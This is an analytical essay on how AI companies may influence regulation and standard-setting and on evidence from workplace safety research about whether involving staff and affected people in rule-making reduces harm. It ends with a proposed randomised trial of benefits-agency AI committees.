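*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. When asked how the industry influences policy, the experts most often mentioned setting the agenda (15 interviews), lobbying and other advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9).

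Companies try to set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or by publishing their own safety practices, which may then become the model for a law. They try to control information by withholding details of their training data and publicising flattering examples. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have the best figures.

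Most of the experts who discussed possible results worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, one of Stigler's main concerns. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might well have disagreed about which rules failed Carpenter and Moss's first requirement.

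The counts are only a rough guide to what companies do. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible methods before asking which ones mattered, which probably prompted some answers. The interviews also took place in early 2024, before there was much AI regulation to capture.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), they found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and they urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But they also say their study doesn't measure the extent of capture. One of their largest categories covers breaches and disputed interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, but a company can break a law without having captured it.

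### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of "high-risk" systems, including some used in workplaces and courts, to an acceptable level. It leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the law, so most companies will probably follow them. A joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards.

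The two bodies don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched for them online, largely on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55% together. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. The true shares may differ, since consultants have more reason than most people to advertise such work. But the European Commission, which requested the standards, acknowledged that industry provides most of the participants.

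A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company that already has an internal policy can set the terms of the discussion.

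Defenders of the industry majority usually cite its expertise, which is a good reason for industry to settle questions such as how to measure a system's error rate, but a poor reason for it to settle how much bias the law should accept. That depends on people's values, as Amsterdam's choice between two definitions of fairness did. The Commission called the majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society was better represented than in other areas of safety regulation. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part, including the time required and the opacity of the process.

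Outsiders can't easily check who proposed which change. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. But when the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents listing them. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its officials attend the committee's meetings and advise on the law but don't draft the standards. The Commission reviews the finished standards before they take legal effect.

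The European Ombudsman still had questions in April about access to minutes, agendas and the list of participants, as its *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) shows. The inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). That clears the Commission of mishandling its own role, but it doesn't settle whether companies skewed the standards in their own favour.

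The membership figures show that companies had an opportunity to capture the standards, but this only begins to meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement. In February 2026 the standards were still unfinished, so nobody could yet compare the final text with the law. To test for capture properly, researchers would need to compare successive drafts, find where protections weakened and identify who asked for each change. The committee's confidentiality rules make the last step very difficult.

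#### The code of practice

Independent chairs appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on drafts. Model developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they would have to follow the code. Civil society groups could send comments but did not get the same access.

Birhane and colleagues say that the code became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. If so, that is some evidence for Carpenter and Moss's second requirement. But the chairs may have weakened the code for other reasons, such as doubts about how far the AI Act allowed them to go, and unequal access doesn't show that the companies caused the changes. Meta refused to sign the final version in 2025, so at least one large developer did not get the code it wanted.

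### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require people who evaluate AI models to have a licence. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

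The bill would govern Anthropic's own products, although companies often send draft laws to legislators and Anthropic knows more than most people about what a test of a powerful model can show. The burden of proof that the bill placed on the government would favour developers, because a court might struggle to find that a catastrophe was imminent when the developer held most of the evidence.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the bill is an attempt to influence a law and can't yet be a case of capture, because Congress has not passed it. Anthropic clearly had a part in the bill, but its intent is unclear. The company might have wanted to protect itself, or it might have thought only a modest bill could pass. Its dispute with the Department of War shows that it sometimes accepts large losses to keep a safety rule, though it had written that rule itself.

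Whether the bill would serve the public also depends on what it is compared with. It might be weaker than the rival bill and still be better than no federal law. But if it cancelled stronger state laws without replacing their protections, some people would be less safe than before. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws after the draft leaked, which suggests that publishing a draft early can help, though the company might have corrected the wording anyway.

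### Staff representatives, public panels and researchers

Employers can win over the people who are supposed to represent staff. The sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that brought local farming interests into its decisions to gain their support. He found that co-optation could also work in reverse, since those interests then changed some of the agency's policies.

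The crudest method is to pay representatives. In the 2000s, German courts convicted Klaus Volkert, the head of Volkswagen's works council, which represents staff, and Peter Hartz, the company's personnel chief, over secret bonuses the company paid Volkert. Such clear evidence of intent is rare. A representative is more likely to change gradually. Someone who spends every week with managers and depends on them for information may begin to find the managers' objections reasonable. Some will be, so a change of mind is weak evidence of capture. A better sign would be that the representative stopped passing on complaints that colleagues were still making.

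Since 1935 American law has forbidden employers to dominate organisations that deal with them on workers' behalf. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied this rule to Electromation, a non-union manufacturer that had set up committees of staff and managers to discuss matters such as absences and pay. The rule might also apply to an employer that set up a similar committee on AI monitoring.

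A public panel has a similar weakness if its sponsor picks the members, as project leaders usually do in participatory AI design. Even without choosing people who agree with it, the sponsor can get much the same result by choosing people who are polite, easy to reach and new to the subject. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple check called the standing gap, which compares the groups named in a policy document with the people who sat on the body that drafted it. A welfare rule that mentions claimants on every page but was drafted by a body with no claimants has a large gap. The check can't show whether claimants who took part had any influence.

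Companies can influence research without changing any researcher's mind. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies support academics who already hold convenient views. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers think an AI system is safe and 50 think it is dangerous, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company funds 20 of the first group so that they can publish three papers each, that group's output rises from 50 papers to 90, while the second group's stays at 50. A manager who read all the papers would find almost two thirds of them reassuring, even though every researcher had been honest.

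Independent researchers also often need the companies' computing power and data. Birhane and colleagues note that large technology companies sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. Another of Wei and colleagues' interviewees asked a circle of corporate critics at such a conference how many had been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large percentage had.

Better evidence comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which summarises medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results for a product about 27% more often than other studies did. The usual measures of a study's quality did not explain the difference. No comparable figure exists for AI, and this one can't show how much of the gap comes from choosing which questions to study. Even so, organisations should at least ask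 who paid for the product research they rely on.

### Have the remedies been tested?

Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency alone would control the industry's influence. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, and the participants did not correct for it enough. Merely asking an AI committee's members to declare their interests may therefore make biased advice worse. Publishing the membership list and successive drafts, by contrast, lets outsiders work out who changed a rule.

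In a laboratory experiment, the economist Klaus Abbink (2004) found that rotating officials, so that they were regularly paired with different potential bribers, reduced both bribes and bad decisions. Results from real factory audits are mixed. Teams with a returning inspector reported slightly fewer violations, but Gujarat's limit on repeat audits did not stop false reports. Rotation also deprives a committee of its longest-serving members' experience, which might make it more dependent on the supplier's experts.

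Gujarat's central fund for auditors is the most promising example of public funding, but nobody has tested it separately from the other changes made with it. The EU already subsidises consumer groups and trade unions that take part in standard-setting, but Corporate Europe Observatory still found few civil society members on the AI committee. More money might help such groups attend, but it can also make them dependent on the funder. A claimants' group that relies on a city's grants may hesitate to criticise the city.

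A 1994 reform in Germany made it possible to test whether board seats alone change decisions. Some newly formed companies no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older ones still did. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change and found that worker seats had little or no effect on wages. So the workers did not use their seats to take over the company, but a third of the votes may also have been too few to win much. This result concerns pay and may not predict what happens to rules on AI.

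The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists proposals, including binding rules on contact between government and industry, that Birhane and colleagues draw from campaigns over tobacco, drugs and oil. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a plan to let the European Commission, a public body, preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws. The Commission would still need the companies' technical knowledge.

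Balancing seats works only if the organisation knows whom each member represents. The seven delegates who shared a line manager would have looked balanced if the committee had counted only their countries. An organisation that limits any one interest to a third of the seats should therefore count seats by employer and require consultants to name their clients.

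## Whether wider involvement reduces harm

An organisation's AI rules may protect nobody even if it balances the seats on its AI committee, publishes every draft and pays members for their time. It is hard to tell whether wider involvement makes people safer, because involvement changes how much harm they report as well as how much occurs.

Suppose a hospital group has 100 AI incidents a year and staff report 20% of them, so it records 20. Nurses then help write the rules. Incidents fall to 80, but the nurses now know what to report and expect managers to act on it, so the share reported rises to 50% and the group records 40. Anyone who looked only at the records would conclude that involving nurses had doubled the harm, when it had cut it by a fifth. To calculate the true change, the group needs to know the share reported before and after, which means searching for incidents that nobody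 reported. Here, records doubled and the share reported rose by a factor of 2.5, so incidents changed by a factor of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8.

Selection is also a problem. A careful employer may both consult its staff and maintain its equipment, so its low accident rate is weak evidence that consultation works. But Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, found that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces, which would make them look useless or even dangerous in a simple comparison.

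Workplace safety researchers have struggled with both problems for decades, and their results are the best available guide to what wider involvement in writing AI rules might achieve.

### British safety committees

The most influential figure comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), which used a 1990 survey of British workplaces to study 432 private manufacturing sites. It estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees at sites where managers handled safety without consulting anyone, and 5.7 fewer at sites with a safety committee whose worker members were all appointed by unions. British safety authorities began to say that union representatives and joint committees were associated with over 50% fewer injuries, and the TUC, the country's union federation, still cites the study in *The Union Effect*.

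Even the original results only partly supported the case for unions. Committees with no union appointees had 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000, which was nearly as good a result. Mixed committees had 3.4 fewer, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, rebuilt the analysis as closely as they could and got very different numbers. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 without consultation and 4.5 with an all-union committee, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original model had 42 variables for 432 sites, and some of its categories contained a dozen sites or fewer, so small differences in how the researchers sorted the sites could change the estimates.

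When Nichols and colleagues grouped all forms of consultation together, the injury rate was 2.9 with consultation and 3.4 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a 1998 survey they again found a small gap, but it widened to 26 with a committee and 36 without once they allowed for the possibility that injuries also influence whether a workplace has a committee. Another team analysing the 1998 survey found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had representation, but better reporting would also produce that result.

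Nichols and colleagues concluded that safety should not be left to management alone, but they could not tell from the data which kind of committee worked best. Walters held a professorship named after the TUC, so he had little reason to attack the statistic it favoured most. I would be cautious about even the modest conclusion Nichols and colleagues reached, because the estimated benefit ranges from half an injury to ten injuries per 1,000, depending on the method.

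### Unions in American coal mines

One way around the reporting problem is to count harms that are hard to hide. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared union and non-union mines among more than 2,600 underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. She allowed for differences such as size, age, location and past safety penalties. The table shows her main estimates, starting with the injuries easiest to leave unreported.

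| | Union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Injuries such as strains, which often develop gradually | 35% more |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Injuries such as fractures, burns and amputations | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

A likely reason for the higher injury total in union mines is that union miners reported strains that other miners kept quiet about, perhaps for fear of losing their jobs. The difference in total injuries also disappeared when Morantz added confidential data on geology and mining methods. A researcher with only the total would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous.

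The estimate for deaths is imprecise because deaths are rare, with 75 at union mines and 278 at the far more numerous non-union mines. The true reduction could plausibly be from 29% to 83%, and in 2005–2010 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for serious injuries is more precise, a reduction of 14% to 32%, but this reduction appeared clearly only after the late 1990s and mainly in larger mines. Studies of the 1970s found either no benefit from unions or more injuries at union mines.

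Morantz could not rule out other differences between the mines, such as more experienced workers in the unionised mines. If dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, as most researchers believe, she may instead have underestimated the benefit of unionisation.

The miners' union was unusually powerful. Its local committees did their own inspections and accompanied government inspectors. Under the union's main contract, they could also shut down a hazardous part of a mine in extreme cases, whereas few people on an AI committee can switch off the system.

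### Narrow votes and a randomised trial

Researchers can reduce selection bias by comparing workplaces where a union barely won an election with those where it barely lost. A workplace that voted 51% in favour probably resembles one that voted 49%, apart from the union. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) used American elections and found no detectable effect on the average accident rate, although rates shifted downwards among workplaces with fewer than two cases a year per 100 full-time workers. *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (Sojourner, 2014) could not determine whether unions had little effect on deaths or the data were too noisy to reveal an effect.

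These results weaken the case for a large general benefit, but a union that has just won a narrow vote may have much less power than the miners' union did. Better reporting could also have hidden a fall in accidents. Sojourner and Yang (2015) found a clearer effect on inspections. After a narrow union win, government inspectors visited more often, cited more violations and imposed higher penalties. Some of the benefit of involving staff may therefore come from the outsiders they call in.

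The strongest design is a trial that assigns committees at random. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 people, the government required garment factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 clothing buyers to enforce the law at a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories. The buyers gave committee members a little training and monitored the factories for six months.

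Committees in the chosen factories met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of physical safety and workers' safety awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, a small improvement. The share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15–16%. Injuries in the official registers rose slightly because factories recorded more minor ones. Boudreau might have concluded that the committees did harm if she had relied on the registers.

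The gains came only from the better-managed factories. In the badly managed ones, workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Four to five months later, the safety index was still higher in the chosen factories, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The trial was also too small to detect effects on deaths or severe injuries. Still, it is the most convincing evidence here that a stronger committee can itself make a workplace safer. The committees seem to have worked mainly by passing information between workers and managers, which an AI committee could plausibly do too.

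### Seats on company boards

Worker seats on boards have had smaller effects than either supporters or opponents predicted. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a German reform that stopped requiring these seats at newer companies. They ruled out wage effects larger than about 4% and found no sign that worker directors discouraged investment. *Voice at Work* (2025) studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers representation on boards or advisory councils in companies with at least 150 employees. Productivity rose, but measures of job quality improved slightly at most.

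Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, give three reasons for these modest results. Worker directors are nearly always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European employers already consult staff informally. Industry-wide wage agreements and labour laws also already deal with some of the problems that board seats might solve. This research covers pay, jobs and company performance rather than injuries, so it can't show whether worker directors make anyone safer.

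In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began requiring companies to have a majority of independent directors, which reduced recorded injuries even though it gave workers no board seats. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared companies that had to change their boards with those that already complied. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that injury and illness rates fell by 9% relative to the average, and the probability of breaking federal safety standards fell by 17%.

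The companies spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. The fall in violations is hard to explain by underreporting, although a pay target could tempt managers to discourage injury reports. The gains came mostly in companies whose large shareholders were long-term investors with a record of favouring employees. The gains were smaller where unions were strong, so independent directors and unions may partly substitute for each other. For AI rules, this supports the case for a board that can question executives. Most of the frontier AI companies did not describe such a board in their safety frameworks.

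### Measured results from AI

There is less evidence about AI itself, and much of it concerns opinions. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 440 German companies with works councils, which have legal rights over some workplace decisions. Of the 233 councils interviewed, 53% said they were involved in introducing new technology, but only 35% in planning it. Thirty-one companies had a specific agreement on AI, up from 4 in the 2024 survey.

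The 2024 survey found that employees accepted AI more readily where works councils were involved. But the researchers asked managers and council members about acceptance, not employees. In 2025, 40% of council members thought acceptance was high, compared with 25% of managers. Surveys in seven countries for OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* also link consultation to better outcomes for workers, but they rely on respondents' own reports of those outcomes.

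Satisfaction is a poor substitute for a measure of harm. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge imaginary workplaces with different safety systems. They thought AI monitoring would be as effective as human supervisors but would make the job less satisfying and less meaningful. Adding a human supervisor to the AI hardly helped. A committee that aimed to please staff might reject such a system even if it prevented accidents. It might have good reasons to, but staff could then be more satisfied and still have more accidents.

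Research on industrial robots comes closer to measured results. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, linked German employment records to data on which plants had installed robots. Existing workers were less likely to lose their jobs during automation if their plant had a works council. *Technologisation*, an account of the research by ZEW, Schlenker's institute, adds that robots raised productivity more in plants with works councils. Schlenker thinks the councils help to choose suitable robots and make sure staff are properly trained. Job loss is a harm that appears in official records, but it falls on the people the council represents.

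Some AI studies measure what a system or its users did. The chatbot trained on the public's principles was less biased in tests, and Allegheny County's screeners corrected some wrong scores. But the tests did not follow real users, and the screeners were applying the rules rather than writing them. The effect of worker voice on companies' use of AI is "largely unstudied", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils that runs until September 2028. Its results should help fill this gap, though mainly on jobs, skills and the kinds of AI that companies adopt.

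### From injured workers to wrongly refused claimants

The findings on injuries carry over better to harms that staff suffer themselves, such as an AI scheduling system that leaves nurses exhausted, than to harms suffered by patients and claimants. A miner on a safety committee can see a loose roof and has a strong personal reason to report it, but a caseworker on an AI committee is not harmed when a system wrongly refuses somebody's benefits, and may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

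Staff and outsiders can even have opposing interests. Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, compared American plants after narrow union elections between 1991 and 2020. Plants where the union won handled a smaller amount of toxic waste on site, through recycling, treatment and burning for energy. Handling that waste is dangerous for workers but can keep it away from the neighbours. The reduction doesn't prove that the neighbours were worse off, since the plants may also have produced less waste, but it shows why making a workplace safer may not make everyone safer.

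The same could happen with AI. Caseworkers might ask for a rule that lets them close a case once they have followed the system's recommendation. The rule would protect them from blame, but it could leave a family with nobody willing to correct a mistake. Claimants on the committee would have a reason to object.

Wrongful refusals are also harder to count than deaths in a coal mine, which the authorities will almost certainly hear about. Many wrongful refusals never lead to a complaint, so the only reliable way to measure them is to have someone independent decide a random sample of applications again.

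### Delay, vetoes and rules that nobody follows

Involving more people takes time, and the delay can do harm. Suppose an AI system would prevent 30 wrongful refusals of benefits a month, and consulting claimants postpones it by three months. The delay then leads to 90 wrongful refusals. If the claimants' changes to the rules prevent another 5 refusals a month, they take 18 months to offset those 90. If the agency replaces the system after a year, they never do. But if the system would have caused more wrongful refusals than it prevented without those changes, the delay itself would have reduced harm.

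Employees may keep using AI while a rule is delayed. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that more than half of German employees already use AI at work, mostly without their employer having introduced it. While a committee debates the wording of a rule, those employees have no rules or outdated ones. A short interim rule on confidential data would reduce the danger.

Vetoes can also lead employers to move decisions to places where the veto doesn't apply. German employers usually need the works council's agreement before they use AI to evaluate staff. An interviewee in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026) said that companies increasingly have sensitive staff analysis done elsewhere to avoid negotiating over it, so employees get less protection than a compromise would have given them. An employer can similarly avoid special rules for AI by calling a system ordinary software. In Krzywdzinski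 and Wotschack's survey, 28% of council members said they disagreed with management about what counted as AI, up from 22% a year earlier.

A veto can also keep a harmful practice going. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) favours strong rights for workers but accepts that blocking technology could preserve dangerous tasks. Boudreau, however, found no loss of productivity from safety committees and could rule out a fall of more than about 3%, though her committees had no general power to stop production.

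Finally, a committee may avoid a veto by agreeing on wording too vague to require anything. Managers, nurses and patients could all accept "staff must use AI responsibly", but that doesn't tell a nurse whether to trust a dose suggested by AI. Or each group may insist on its own clause until the policy runs to 60 pages. A committee could test a draft by giving ten employees a realistic case and asking what the rule requires. If they give several different answers, the rule needs rewriting, even if every group approved it.

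### A trial that could settle it

A national benefits agency would be a good place for a trial because it has many offices that do the same work. Suppose 160 offices are about to receive the same AI system for screening applications. Each would write its own usage rules, and a lottery would decide who sat on its committee:

- In 40 offices, managers and their specialists would write the rules alone.
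- In 40, caseworkers would join them.
- In 40, claimants would join them.
- In the last 40, both caseworkers and claimants would join.

With this arrangement, researchers could measure the effect of involving claimants by comparing the 80 offices that had them with the 80 that did not, and use the same offices to measure the effect of involving caseworkers. All committees would have the same number of members, paid hours, access to the supplier's documents and help from an independent adviser, so that extra time or advice could not explain a better result. Each group on a committee would have to approve the final rules, so that the trial tested a binding say rather than consultation. If a committee could not agree by the deadline, its office would use a standard set of rules and stay in the group the lottery had assigned it to.

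Committees should also be free to reject the system, as Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted to. The trial would therefore have to measure errors among all applications, including those an office handled without AI.

The main measure would be the share of applicants wrongly refused. A central fund would pay reviewers from outside the agency to decide a random sample of applications again. The reviewers would not know which kind of committee had written the rules or, as far as possible, what the office had decided. They would contact applicants for missing documents, because a file can look complete and still be wrong. A second reviewer would repeat a tenth of the cases to check the first one's accuracy. When the reviewers found a wrongful refusal, the agency would have to correct it and pay what it owed.

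The sample would have to be large. Suppose offices without claimants on the committee wrongly refuse 5% of applicants, and adding claimants would reduce this to 4%, the same one-fifth reduction as in the hospital example. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 6,700 applications on each side if every case were independent. But cases in the same office tend to resemble one another, because the same people handle them. If this correlation is slight (0.005) and reviewers check 150 cases per office, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 149 × 0.005, or about 1.75, to roughly 11,750 applications on each side. Each side would then need about 80 offices, which would supply 12,000 cases.

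At an hour per case, the 24,000 reviews would take about 14 people working full-time for a year. This is expensive, but would cost far less than Robodebt did. A trial of this size could still miss a smaller benefit, and would provide little evidence about rare disasters or the most dangerous models.

The trial should last about two and a half years. Reviewers would spend the first six months measuring errors under the existing rules while the committees wrote new ones, and would then follow the offices for two years. Boudreau's results suggest that a few months would be too short, because an early improvement may fade. The agency would have to give every office the same software updates at the same time, and keep the committees' drafts confidential during the trial so that offices did not copy one another.

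Researchers should also record complaints, processing times, staff injuries and how often employees followed the rules. Comparing complaints with the reviewers' findings would show how much involvement had changed reporting. The researchers should publish their analysis plan before the trial begins, so that nobody can search the measures afterwards for one that favours their side.
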